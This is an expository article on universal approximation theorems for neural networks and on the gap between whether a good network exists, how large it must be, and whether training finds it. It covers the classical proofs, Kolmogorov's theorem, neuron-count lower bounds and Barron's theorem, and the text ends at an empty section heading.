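# Universal approximation theorems and what neural networks can efficiently learn

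## What a network is, how it is trained, and three separate questions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training changes those constants, a little at a time, until the function roughly reproduces a rule linking inputs to outputs, called the target function. For example, the target function might match each photograph of an animal to the animal's name. A universal approximation theorem is a proof that networks of some kind can come as close as anyone likes to every continuous target function, meaning one whose output never jumps when the input changes only slightly. Mathematicians had proved the classical versions by 1993. In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) tells students that they have probably heard the result "invoked in somewhat mystical ways".

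These theorems establish that a good network exists. They do not establish that any computer could hold it or that training on real data would find it.

### The network

The simplest network that the theorems cover takes a list x of d numbers (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say) and returns one number:

f(x) = c₁ s(a₁·x + b₁) + c₂ s(a₂·x + b₂) + … + cₖ s(aₖ·x + bₖ)

Each s(aᵢ·x + bᵢ) is a neuron. It multiplies each input number by a separate weight, adds up the products (giving aᵢ·x), adds a constant bᵢ, and applies a fixed function s, called the activation function, to the result. The network's output is a weighted sum of the k neurons' outputs, with weights cᵢ. Training changes the a's, b's and c's, which people commonly call "weights" as a group. The formula has k(d + 2) of them, so a network with 100 neurons that takes grey images of 28 by 28 pixels has 78,600 weights.

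The k neurons form a hidden layer between the input and the output, and k is the width of that layer. In a deeper network, a second hidden layer takes the outputs of the first as its inputs, and so on. Depth here means the number of hidden layers, as in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024). Some texts also count the output layer, so the formula above is a depth-two network in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026).

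The activation function s must be nonlinear. If its graph were a straight line, each layer would only scale, shift and add its inputs, and a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. One common choice is ReLU, the function max(t, 0), which is 0 for negative t and equals t otherwise. An older one is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The oldest is the threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1.

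A small case shows the formula at work. Take two input bits and the target "exactly one of them is 1", which logicians call exclusive or. A single threshold neuron cannot compute this, a limitation that Marvin Minsky pointed out and that Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, holds responsible for the first slump in neural network research. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

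f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When both inputs are 0, both neurons give 0. When only one input is 1, the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0. When both inputs are 1, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. So a network of width two can represent exclusive or, meaning that some setting of its weights computes it. A person found this setting by thinking about the problem, but nobody can do that for a photograph classifier, so its weights have to come from data.

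### Training

The data are a sample of m examples, each an input paired with its correct output. A loss function scores each prediction, for instance by the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. The empirical risk is the average loss over the sample, and the risk is the average loss over the whole distribution that the examples came from, including inputs outside the sample. People care about the risk, but they can only estimate it because they don't know the distribution, whereas they can compute the empirical risk from the sample. A network has overfitted when it has in effect memorised its examples, so that its loss is low on the sample but much higher on new inputs.

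Gradient descent lowers the empirical risk. Write w for the list of all the weights and L(w) for the empirical risk that they produce. The gradient of L is a list of slopes, one per weight, each the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone rose. One step moves every weight against its slope:

new w = w − η × (gradient of L at w)

The learning rate η is a small positive number. Suppose the model is f(x) = wx, with a single weight w that is currently 1, and the sample is one example with input 2 and correct output 6. The model predicts 2, so the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls as w rises. With η = 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, the prediction from 2 to 3.6, and the loss from 16 to 5.76, and then the procedure repeats.

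With a million examples, a full step takes a lot of computation because every slope is an average over all of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the slopes from one randomly chosen example or a small random batch. Each step is noisy but right on average, and it takes far less computation.

Every run has to start somewhere, and the usual start, or initialisation, is a random draw of the weights. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that each draw is a different function and the beginning of a different path through the space of weights. A bad draw can end the matter at once. Petersen and Zech give a network with a single trainable number b:

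f(x) = ReLU(b − ReLU(x))

If b is negative, the output is 0 for every x, and it stays 0 when b changes slightly. The slope is therefore exactly zero, and gradient descent leaves b unchanged. Now let the target function be this same formula with b = 1. A tiny network can match this target perfectly, but training that starts at b = −1 will never reach it, even with unlimited, error-free data. Training that starts at b = 0.5 will move b towards 1, given some examples with x below 0.5 and a small enough learning rate. A whole deep network can fail in a similar way if its initial weights are wrong, returning the same constant for every input, which *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) calls being "dead on arrival".

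One stuck number is a toy example, and practitioners choose activation functions and starting weights partly to avoid such traps, but the general difficulty remains. The loss for the one-weight model f(x) = wx is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so steps downhill lead to the bottom. A network's loss is generally not convex. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in the review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that even a proof that training comes to rest at a flat point gives no bound on how far the loss there is above its lowest possible value. Petersen and Zech ask why the results are still so often good in practice, and they have only partial answers.

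### Three parts of the error

Four functions help to say where a trained network's error comes from. Let p be the best possible predictor of any kind. Let g be the best network of the chosen size and shape, judged on the whole distribution. Let h be the network of that size with the lowest loss on the sample. And let t be the network that training actually returned. With R for the risk, the excess error of t splits exactly:

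R(t) − R(p) = [R(g) − R(p)] + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(t) − R(h)]

This form of the split comes from Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The first bracket is the approximation error, which is how far the best network of this size is from p. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the network that best fits the sample may not be the one closest to p. The third is the optimisation error, which arises when training stops short of the best fit to the sample.

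For example, if the four risks, from p to t, were 0.10, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.30, the excess error would be 0.20, of which 0.02 would be approximation error, 0.05 estimation error and 0.13 optimisation error. A theorem guaranteeing that a wider network could reduce the approximation error to nearly zero would address only a tenth of this network's excess error.

That tenth is the only part an approximation theorem bounds. Sutherland shows how the theorem leads to a bound on the risk. If the loss changes by at most M for each unit of change in a prediction, then a network that stays within ε of p on every input has a risk at most Mε above that of p. When p is continuous, universal approximation guarantees that a large enough network can make ε as small as we like. This argument doesn't involve a sample or a training procedure. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, describes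 the approximation part of the subject as a claim about existence: "there exists a deep network which achieves low error".

Reducing one of the three parts of the error can increase another. In Bottou and Bousquet's account, a larger family of functions lowers the approximation error, but it usually raises the estimation error, because there are more ways to fit the sample by accident, and it takes longer to search. More examples lower the estimation error but also take more computing time. When that time is the limiting resource, optimising less precisely can give better results. Of the four gradient methods they compared, the two stochastic ones were the worst at minimising the loss on the sample, but they reached a given accuracy on new data soonest as problems grew large, because they used the time saved on precision to process more examples. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, so it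 is at best a rough guide to networks. The rule that larger families raise the estimation error is also doubtful for networks. Practitioners routinely use more weights than examples and often get good results, even though the classical bounds on estimation error are uninformative in that case.

Theorists have mostly handled the parts one or two at a time. Jiao and colleagues describe three styles of analysis in their review. Two set the optimisation error to zero by studying the network that fits the sample best, without addressing how to compute it. A published guarantee about "neural networks" may therefore concern a network that no known procedure finds. The third style analyses an actual training algorithm, but it requires a special architecture made of many small networks side by side and an extra step that keeps the weights within fixed limits.

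### Polynomial and exponential growth

"As large as it needs to be" doesn't specify how large, and the required size can grow with the problem in two very different ways. Growth like n², where n is the size of the problem (for instance, the number of inputs), is polynomial, with n in the base, while growth like 2ⁿ is exponential, with n in the exponent.

| n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
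| 30 | 900 | about 1.07 billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second takes about a second for 2³⁰ steps and some forty trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰. Faster hardware hardly helps with the exponential problem. Doubling the speed raises the size that can be solved in the same time from n = 30 to only n = 31, compared with 42 for the quadratic problem. A hundred inputs is also a small number, since even the small grey image above has 784.

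Computer scientists therefore use "efficient" to mean polynomial. Bottou and Bousquet trace this usage in learning theory to Leslie Valiant, who called a problem "learnable" if some algorithm can solve it approximately, with high probability, in polynomial time. Here, "efficiently learnable" means that a training procedure finds a good network using time and data that grow polynomially with the size of the problem. This is a coarse distinction, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial but at n = 100 would keep the same computer busy for about three thousand years. Exponential growth in steps, neurons or examples, however, rules out large problems altogether. Zhao writes that a theorem that requires exponentially many neurons can be "mathematically correct and practically uninformative at the same time".

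### Three questions

We can ask three questions about any target function. Can any network approximate it well? How large must the network be? Will training find such a network from the available data?

The first two questions both concern approximation error, first with unlimited network size and then with a limit on it. The third concerns both optimisation and estimation error, because training can get stuck or can fit a misleading sample. If training succeeds with networks of a given size, then networks can approximate the function, and the size needed is no larger than that. But answers to the first two questions do not imply that training will succeed, as the network with the single number b shows. Hutter summarises this by saying that representation is necessary but not sufficient for learnability.

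Sutherland applies the questions to an ambitious target, the next bit of a very smart human's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Some network approximates that function, but it would need a very large number of weights, and very large values for them, at least if it is built as in the proofs. A very big decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the input, could also approximate the function, though people seldom say that decision trees can do anything. Sutherland answers "Maybe not" both to whether the networks people care about need weights as large as those in the proofs and to whether gradient descent comes close to the best fit.

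AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. People who argue about it often start with something a network could compute, such as a search for ways to reach a goal nobody gave it, and then predict what training will produce. That prediction depends on the third question, but a universal approximation theorem answers only the first.

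## 1957 to 1993: proofs that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network can compute if its inputs feed straight into a single threshold neuron, an arrangement known as a single-layer perceptron. Exclusive or, as mentioned above, is beyond such a network. Its neuron outputs 1 only when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least 0, so four conditions would have to hold at once:

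| Inputs | Correct output | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b ≥ 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b ≥ 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

The first and last conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, and the middle two add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. No weights satisfy both, so neither more data nor better training can help.

Minsky and Papert left open whether networks with more layers could do better. By the late 1980s, such networks were doing well in many applications. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), Hornik, Stinchcombe and White asked whether these successes came from a general capability or were "merely flukes".

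### Kolmogorov's theorem, irrelevant or relevant

A theorem from pure mathematics seemed to have settled the matter thirty years earlier. David Hilbert had conjectured, as the thirteenth of his 23 famous problems, that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built out of continuous functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted this, and in 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved something much stronger. Every continuous function f of n variables on a cube is a combination of one-variable functions and addition:

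f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ φ_q( ψ₁q(x₁) + … + ψₙq(xₙ) ), summed over q = 1, …, 2n + 1

For example, the product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which needs only sums and the one-variable functions t²/4 and −t²/4. Kolmogorov's theorem shows that every continuous function can be written exactly using sums and one-variable functions, and that a function of two variables needs at most five outer functions φ and ten inner functions ψ.

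Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that this formula could help explain multilayer networks, since it also alternates between one-variable functions and sums. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, answered that the theorem was irrelevant for two reasons. The inner functions are so irregular that their graphs stay jagged however far one zooms in. The outer functions also depend on f, whereas training needs a fixed expression with adjustable constants. Funahashi, who proved a universal approximation theorem in 1989, also objected that the units in such a network do not apply a given sigmoid.

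Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, replied that both difficulties disappear if we only need an approximation. Kolmogorov's inner functions, like most jagged functions, are constructed as limits of simpler ones. They resemble the Devil's staircase, a curve built by repeatedly putting smaller steps between the existing ones. Stopping the construction after finitely many rounds leaves a staircase, and sums of sigmoids can approximate any staircase. The staircases cut the cube into small boxes with gaps between them. The network gives each box a value of f, but its output in the gaps is not controlled. The formula therefore has 2n + 1 terms, each with its own shifted set of boxes. A point can fall into the gaps of at most n terms, so it lies inside a box for the majority of them.

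Kurkova's repair works, but it gives up the original's exact equality and fixed number of units. The result is a universal approximation theorem for two hidden layers, and by 1991 several people had already proved one for a single hidden layer. She acknowledged this but argued that a direct construction is still useful because it gives an upper bound on the number of neurons. Neither side showed that training would find the functions.

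Hornik and his co-authors pointed out that Kolmogorov's theorem limits the number of units and lets the functions inside them vary with the target, while practitioners choose one activation function in advance and add units until the fit is good enough. They concluded that the theorem "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications".

### The theorems of 1989

Practitioners therefore needed a theorem that fixed the activation function and let the width vary. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved one for any continuous activation function s that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. For any continuous function f on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network G with one hidden layer and activation function s satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x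 in the cube. The theorem sets no limit on the network's width or the size of its weights.

Hornik and colleagues had independently reached a similar result. Their activation function may jump, as the threshold does, as long as it never decreases. For targets that jump, they proved a weaker guarantee: some network has a probability below ε of being off by more than ε on a randomly drawn input. A weaker guarantee is unavoidable for a continuous network, which cannot switch abruptly between classes and must get some inputs near the border wrong. Cybenko showed that the total volume of misclassified inputs can be made arbitrarily small, but his result does not control where they are.

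Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and does not construct a network. It starts with the set of all functions that one-hidden-layer networks of any width compute. Two networks side by side form a wider network that computes the sum of their outputs, and rescaling a network's output weights rescales its function. So adding or scaling functions in the set always gives another function in the set, just as adding or scaling vectors in a plane through the origin gives another vector in that plane.

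Suppose that some continuous function is at least a fixed distance away from every network. In ordinary space, measuring along the direction perpendicular to a plane through the origin gives zero for every point on the plane but not for every point in space. The Hahn–Banach theorem similarly gives a measurement of functions that is zero for every network but not for every continuous function. By the Riesz representation theorem, this measurement is a weighted total of the function's values, with positive and negative weight spread over the cube.

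A single neuron is also a network, so its weighted total must be zero whatever its incoming weights are. As those weights are multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the sigmoid approaches a step that is 1 on one side of a flat cut through the cube and 0 on the other. The positive and negative parts of the weighting must therefore cancel on each side of every flat cut, and so also on every slab between two parallel cuts. Stacks of thin slabs can approximate a sine or cosine wave running in any direction, so the weighted total of every wave is zero. Fourier analysis shows that only a weighting of zero everywhere has this property. The measurement would then be zero for every continuous function, which contradicts how we chose it, so there is no continuous function that networks cannot approximate.

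In his closing summary, Cybenko described the work as "focused only on existence" and wrote that he strongly suspected most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

### 1993: any activation function except a polynomial

For a few years, researchers proved universality for one family of activation functions after another. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) then replaced this case-by-case approach with a general condition in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. For any activation function that is bounded on every finite interval and has few enough jumps, one-hidden-layer networks are universal if and only if the function is not a polynomial.

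Networks with a polynomial activation function s cannot approximate every continuous function. If s(t) = t², for example, each neuron computes a quadratic function of its inputs, and a sum of quadratics is still quadratic. The best quadratic approximation to x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 has a maximum error of 0.25, so adding neurons cannot reduce the error below that.

The other direction is more surprising, and for smooth activation functions the argument is short. Take two neurons whose incoming weights differ by a tiny amount h, subtract one output from the other, and divide by h. As h shrinks, the result approaches x times the slope of s. Repeating the trick gives x², x³ and every higher power, each multiplied by a higher derivative of s. These derivatives could block the argument only by vanishing everywhere, and that happens only if s is a polynomial. So a network can imitate any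 polynomial, and Karl Weierstrass had proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. With the sigmoid, for instance, two neurons and an added constant are enough to imitate x²:

x² ≈ C [ s(1 + hx) + s(1 − hx) − 2s(1) ], where C is about −11/h²

| h | Size of each output weight | Largest error for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | about 0.001 |
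| 0.01 | about 110,000 | about 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | about 11 million | about 0.0000001 |

The network never gets wider, but each hundredfold gain in accuracy takes output weights a hundred times as large.

The constants bᵢ matter too. Leshno and colleagues point out that without them, networks with the activation function sin(t) compute only odd functions, those for which f(−x) = −f(x). These networks cannot approximate cos(x), even though sine is not a polynomial.

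### A hundred neurons for one curve

For a function of one variable, we can write down a network directly, without the abstract theory. Suppose the target g on the interval from 0 to 1 never has a slope steeper than 1, and we accept an error of 0.01. Sutherland uses 100 threshold neurons, which switch on at 0, 0.01, 0.02, up to 0.99. The first neuron's output weight is g(0), and each later neuron's output weight is the change in g since the previous switching point.

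For g(x) = x²/2, the neuron at 0.51 gets the output weight g(0.51) − g(0.50) = 0.13005 − 0.125 = 0.00505. For the input 0.517, the 52 neurons from 0 to 0.51 are on. Their weights add up to g(0.51) because the intermediate values cancel, so the network returns 0.13005. The correct value is about 0.13364, so the error is less than 0.004. The error never exceeds 0.01, since the input is always within 0.01 of the last switching point and g changes no faster than x. In general, if the steepest slope of the function is M, keeping the error within ε takes M/ε neurons, rounded up.

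Sigmoid neurons can do the same. The online textbook chapter *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives each neuron a large incoming weight such as 1,000. The sigmoid s(wx + b) then looks almost like a step at x = −b/w, so a step at 0.2 needs b = −200. The chapter calls the result a "lookup table for the function", which is a fair description because we had to know g at 100 points to set the weights, and we could have just stored those values.

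### What comes first, the target or the network

In the theorem, the network's width and weights are chosen after the target function and the tolerance. A new target or a stricter tolerance may require a larger network. People often shorten the theorem to "a neural network can approximate any function", which wrongly suggests that one network works for all targets.

Our hundred threshold neurons show how much the order matters. Whatever their weights, their output has at most 101 flat pieces. If the new target is a sine wave that oscillates 1,000 times between inputs 0 and 1, at least one flat piece covers several whole waves. The network's largest error is then at least 1, which is no better than that of a network that always returns 0. The theorem still holds for this target, but the network needs many more neurons.

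It also requires the target to be one fixed function of the input, so it doesn't cover a rule that changes while the network is in use. The target must be continuous if the guarantee is to hold at every input. The inputs must come from a bounded region. For example, our network for x²/2 returns about 0.49 for every input above 0.99, including x = 10, where the correct value is 50.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem does not specify how wide the network must be. The width can be enormous. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, note that a grid with spacing 0.01 has 100 points in one dimension but 10¹⁰ in five. The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the weights, and it involves neither data nor training. Leshno and colleagues wrote in their introduction that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik (1991) wrote in his abstract that continuous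 mappings "can be learned", although his result was about approximation.

### Polynomials and lookup tables are universal too

The theorem does not show why multilayer networks succeed in practice, although Hornik and colleagues ended their paper by attributing those successes to universal approximation rather than to chance. Polynomials are also universal, and the 1993 proof establishes that networks are universal by showing that they can approximate polynomials. A lookup table is universal too, because it can divide the input region into cells, store one value of the target function for each, and make the cells small enough to reach any desired accuracy. If universality explained why a method succeeds on photographs or speech, lookup tables would work as well as networks do.

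Another result in the 1989 paper is that a network with n hidden neurons can exactly reproduce any outputs, even random ones, for any n distinct inputs. So a network's ability to fit a sample is no evidence that it will give a good answer on a new input.

A version of the objection that Hornik and colleagues raised against Kolmogorov's theorem therefore applies to their own, which covers the activation functions that practitioners use but not the way they find the weights. Hornik and colleagues treated learning as a separate problem and cited statistical work by White on how fast the number of neurons may grow with the number of examples. Their theorem does support their more modest conclusion that if a network fails at a task, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons, or the lack of any definite relation between input and output. The theorem rules out failures like the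 perceptron's on exclusive or, where no weights would have worked at any size.

### Universal with a fixed number of weights

Two later lines of work distinguish more sharply between whether a good network exists and whether training can find it. The first shows that the network need not be large. In 1999 Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved that, with a certain smooth, steadily rising, S-shaped activation function, a network of two hidden layers is universal at a size fixed before the target and tolerance are chosen. For one input, their formula has 99 adjustable numbers.

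Leshno and colleagues had already noted the trick behind such results for functions of one variable. A countable list of functions can include a close approximation to every continuous function on an interval, so we can design an activation function whose graph contains the whole list, one entry after another. A single neuron can then approximate any target, because its weight and its constant b select the right stretch of the graph. The exact values of these two numbers hold all the information about the target. Neighbouring entries can be unrelated, so a poor fit at one entry doesn't show how to adjust the two numbers. Yarotsky (2024), in *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*, comments that the proof for the fixed-size network "has nothing to do with the method of gradient descent".

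Yarotsky gives a much simpler example of the same gap. Suppose a model has one adjustable number w and outputs the pair (sin w, sin √2w). As w ranges over all real numbers, these pairs come arbitrarily close to every point of the square from −1 to 1, so the model is universal for this small family of targets. Suppose we then train it by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), starting at w = 0. If the target is (0.5, −0.5), w = 88.488 matches both numbers to within 0.001. But the loss initially falls as w decreases, so training moves away from that solution and stops near w = −0.07, where the output is about (−0.07, −0.10), hardly closer to the target than at the start. Yarotsky proved that training gets stuck this way for almost every target in the square.

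Models with very few parameters can be trainable in principle. Yarotsky constructed models with only two parameters that gradient flow trains successfully, with probability as close to 1 as desired, on targets described by any finite number of coordinates and drawn from a known probability distribution. The construction divides the space of targets into boxes, then into smaller boxes, and so on without end, and shapes the model at each stage so that training leads into the right box. The resulting model cannot be written as a single elementary formula. Every target the model learns has another arbitrarily close to it that the model does not learn. Universality does not guarantee this trainability, so the model has to be designed for it.

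### Targets that a network approaches but never reaches

The other line of work concerns ordinary networks and the growing weights in the table for x². The errors in that table shrink towards zero, but none reaches it. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues proved in *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) that this is unavoidable for every polynomial target of degree two or more, given enough data points and a common smooth activation function such as the sigmoid. A large enough network of fixed size can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no setting of its weights makes the loss exactly zero. The network's output grows at most in proportion to its inputs, while x² grows faster, so the two cannot be the same function. A further argument shows that they cannot agree even on every point of a large enough finite sample.

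This means that training has no optimal weights to converge to. Kranz and colleagues showed that if gradient flow starts from a low enough loss, the loss tends to zero while the weights grow without limit. Their proof does not cover SGD, so they ran experiments with it and with Adam, a popular variant that adapts its step sizes. They trained small networks with three hidden layers to learn polynomials in up to four variables, using twenty random starts for each of five activation functions. Even from these random starts, the weights grew as the loss fell. The same happened with networks that solved two partial differential equations and with one that classified handwritten digits.

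With ReLU, a best setting of the weights does exist for these polynomial targets. A penalty on large weights, which many practitioners add to the loss anyway, also stops the divergence. Even without these remedies, growing weights are not a failure in the way a stuck parameter is, because the network keeps improving and one can stop training once the error is small enough.

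## From 1989: how many neurons the approximation costs

A hundred threshold neurons can approximate any curve of slope at most 1 to within 0.01, because the network stores the curve's value at 100 points. The same method works for a function of d inputs, but the number of points grows exponentially with d, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

Suppose each of the d inputs lies between 0 and 1, and the target changes by at most M times the largest change in any input. Cutting each axis into M/ε intervals of length ε/M divides the cube into (M/ε)^d cells. The target varies by at most ε within each cell, so a lookup table that stores its value at one point per cell is never wrong by more than ε.

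A network of threshold neurons with two hidden layers can reproduce this table. Each neuron in the first layer compares one input with one cut, so d × M/ε neurons are enough. The second layer has one neuron per cell, which switches on only when all d inputs lie in that cell's intervals. For M = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 10, the first layer needs 100 neurons and the second needs ten billion. For a small greyscale image with 784 inputs, the second layer would need 10⁷⁸⁴.

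### A lower bound for continuous methods

A cleverer construction might need far fewer neurons. Zhao argues that the exponential count is not a quirk of the grid, since a target that is merely continuous can vary independently in every small region. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Take all functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order r never exceed 1 in size, so that a larger r means smoother functions. Suppose that a method describes each function by n numbers, that these numbers depend continuously on the function, and that the error is at most e for every function. Then n is at least of order

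e^(−d/r)

For e = 0.1, d = 10 and r = 1, the formula gives 10¹⁰ neurons. It gives the same number for e = 0.1, d = 20 and r = 2, because doubling the smoothness offsets doubling the number of inputs. To keep the number of neurons from growing rapidly, smoothness has to rise in proportion to the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and r = 2, the formula gives 10³⁹² neurons.

The n numbers are weights, not neurons. A network with one hidden layer and ten inputs has 12 weights per neuron, so 10¹⁰ weights means about 830 million neurons. The theorem also applies to polynomials and any other method that satisfies its conditions.

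The bound comes from a theorem about spheres that Karol Borsuk proved in 1933. The targets are functions built by dividing the cube into K equal cells and putting a bump in each. Each bump points up or down and can have any height up to a fixed limit, which at least one bump must reach. Turning every bump over changes a target f into −f. Borsuk's theorem implies that if a method describes each target with fewer than K numbers, and those numbers vary continuously with the target, then some f and −f get the same numbers. The method returns the same function for both, so its error on at least one of them is no smaller than the height of the tallest bump.

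When r = 1, a cell with sides of 0.2 can hold a bump 0.1 high. With ten inputs there are 5¹⁰ such cells, so an error below 0.1 requires at least 5¹⁰ numbers, or about ten million. This is about a thousandth of 10¹⁰ because "of order" leaves out a constant factor, but both counts grow exponentially with d.

### Weights that jump

The argument requires the weights to change continuously with the target, but the best weights can jump when the target changes slightly. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt (2001) proved in *Continuity of Approximation by Neural Networks in Lp Spaces* that no continuous rule for choosing a network of limited size keeps the error within a fixed amount of the best possible error on every target.

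Yarotsky was among those who used this freedom. Without the continuity condition, very deep and narrow ReLU networks with n weights can reach an error of order n^(−2r/d), compared with n^(−r/d) at best under the condition. The number of weights needed for a given error therefore falls to about its square root. With r = 1 and e = 0.1, ten inputs require about 100,000 weights instead of ten billion, but 20 inputs again require about ten billion.

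Mao and Xu (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that this saves weights but not information, and they propose counting the bits needed to store the weights. A method that stores m bits can represent at most 2^m functions, and coming within e of every function in the smoothness class takes at least about e^(−d/r) bits, whether or not the weights vary continuously. The 100,000 weights in the example would therefore have to hold roughly 100,000 bits each.

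Mao and Xu's extreme case is a formula with only three adjustable numbers, which can approximate every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1:

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos⌊θ₃x⌋)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, which turns x into a series of steps. To reproduce any pattern of 100 steps with 100 possible heights each, the formula must distinguish 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ cases, so its three numbers need at least 200 digits in total.

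### Counting Boolean functions

Functions are simplest to count when their inputs and output are bits. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, and a Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. There are 16 functions of two bits, about 4.3 billion of five bits, and 2^1,048,576 of 20 bits.

Now count the small circuits. A gate takes two bits and computes one of the 16 functions of them. In a circuit with s gates, each gate can take its two inputs from the n original bits or from other gates, which leaves at most (n + s)² choices. There are therefore at most

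(16(n + s)²)^s

circuits with s gates. For n = 20 and s = 26,000, that is about 2^867,000, so fewer than one function in 2^180,000 has a circuit that small. This count includes the same circuit many times, under different numberings of its gates. A more careful count shows that most functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 52,000 for n = 20 and 1.3 × 10²⁸ for n = 100.

The same limit applies to neural networks. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings, fewer than the number of Boolean functions of 44 bits. No choice of depth, activation function or training method changes this, and each further input bit doubles the number of weights needed. The online essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* applies the count to classifiers of small images of handwritten digits. Specifying an arbitrary classifier would take more bits than the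 observable universe contains. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images to label.

The counting argument doesn't show that any particular function is hard. Many useful functions are easy. For example, a circuit can add two n-bit numbers with about 5n gates.

### Barron's theorem

If most targets are unaffordable, it makes sense to look for a family of cheap ones. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found one using Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves. Each wave has a direction, a frequency and an amplitude. Barron's constant C_f multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency and adds up the results:

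C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

Here ω is a list of d numbers that gives the wave's direction, the length |ω| of that list as a vector is the frequency, and |f̂(ω)| is the amplitude. The single wave 3 cos(2x₁) has C_f = 6. Strong and rapid oscillations make C_f large.

Barron proved that if C_f is finite, then for every N some network with one hidden layer of N sigmoid neurons has an average squared error of at most

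(2RC_f)²/N

on inputs from a ball of radius R. The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. If R = 1 and C_f = 5, the bound is 100/N, so 10,000 neurons bring the typical error down to 0.1, whether there are ten inputs or a thousand. The guarantee concerns the average over inputs, so the error at particular points can be larger.

The proof samples neurons at random, much as an opinion poll samples people. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a sum of steps along that direction can approximate it, as in the one-dimensional construction. Barron used this to show that f, up to an added constant, is the average of an infinite population of neurons, each with an output no larger than 2RC_f. If we draw N neurons at random from that population and average them, the expected squared error is at most (2RC_f)²/N. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, just as a poll's error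 depends on how many people answer and how much they differ, but hardly at all on the size of the country. Since the expected error is an average over all possible draws, at least one draw must meet the bound.

We would have to know the target's Fourier transform to make the draw. Barron also showed that building the network one neuron at a time keeps the same bound, but finding each new neuron still requires a difficult search. He wrote that his result avoided the curse of dimensionality in accuracy "but not in terms of computational complexity".

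### Building blocks fixed in advance

Polynomial and Fourier methods use building blocks fixed in advance and adjust only the weight of each block to fit the target. Barron proved that, for any N such blocks, some target in his family leaves a squared error of at least order (1/N)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, cutting this lower bound to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times as many blocks, whereas Barron's upper bound for networks falls to a tenth with only ten times as many neurons.

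The difference arises because a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many uncorrelated waves of the same frequency, and a small set of fixed basis functions cannot approximate them all well. A neuron's incoming weights can be adjusted to point it in whichever direction the target requires.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short version of the argument using parity functions. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of a chosen set of input bits are 1. The 2^d parity functions on d bits are all uncorrelated, and N fixed blocks can account for at most a fraction N/2^d of their total variation. To keep the mean squared error at 0.1 for every parity on 20 bits, a method needs at least 0.9 × 2²⁰ blocks, or about 944,000. A network with adjustable incoming weights can represent any of these parities with 20 threshold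 neurons.

### When the constant is exponential

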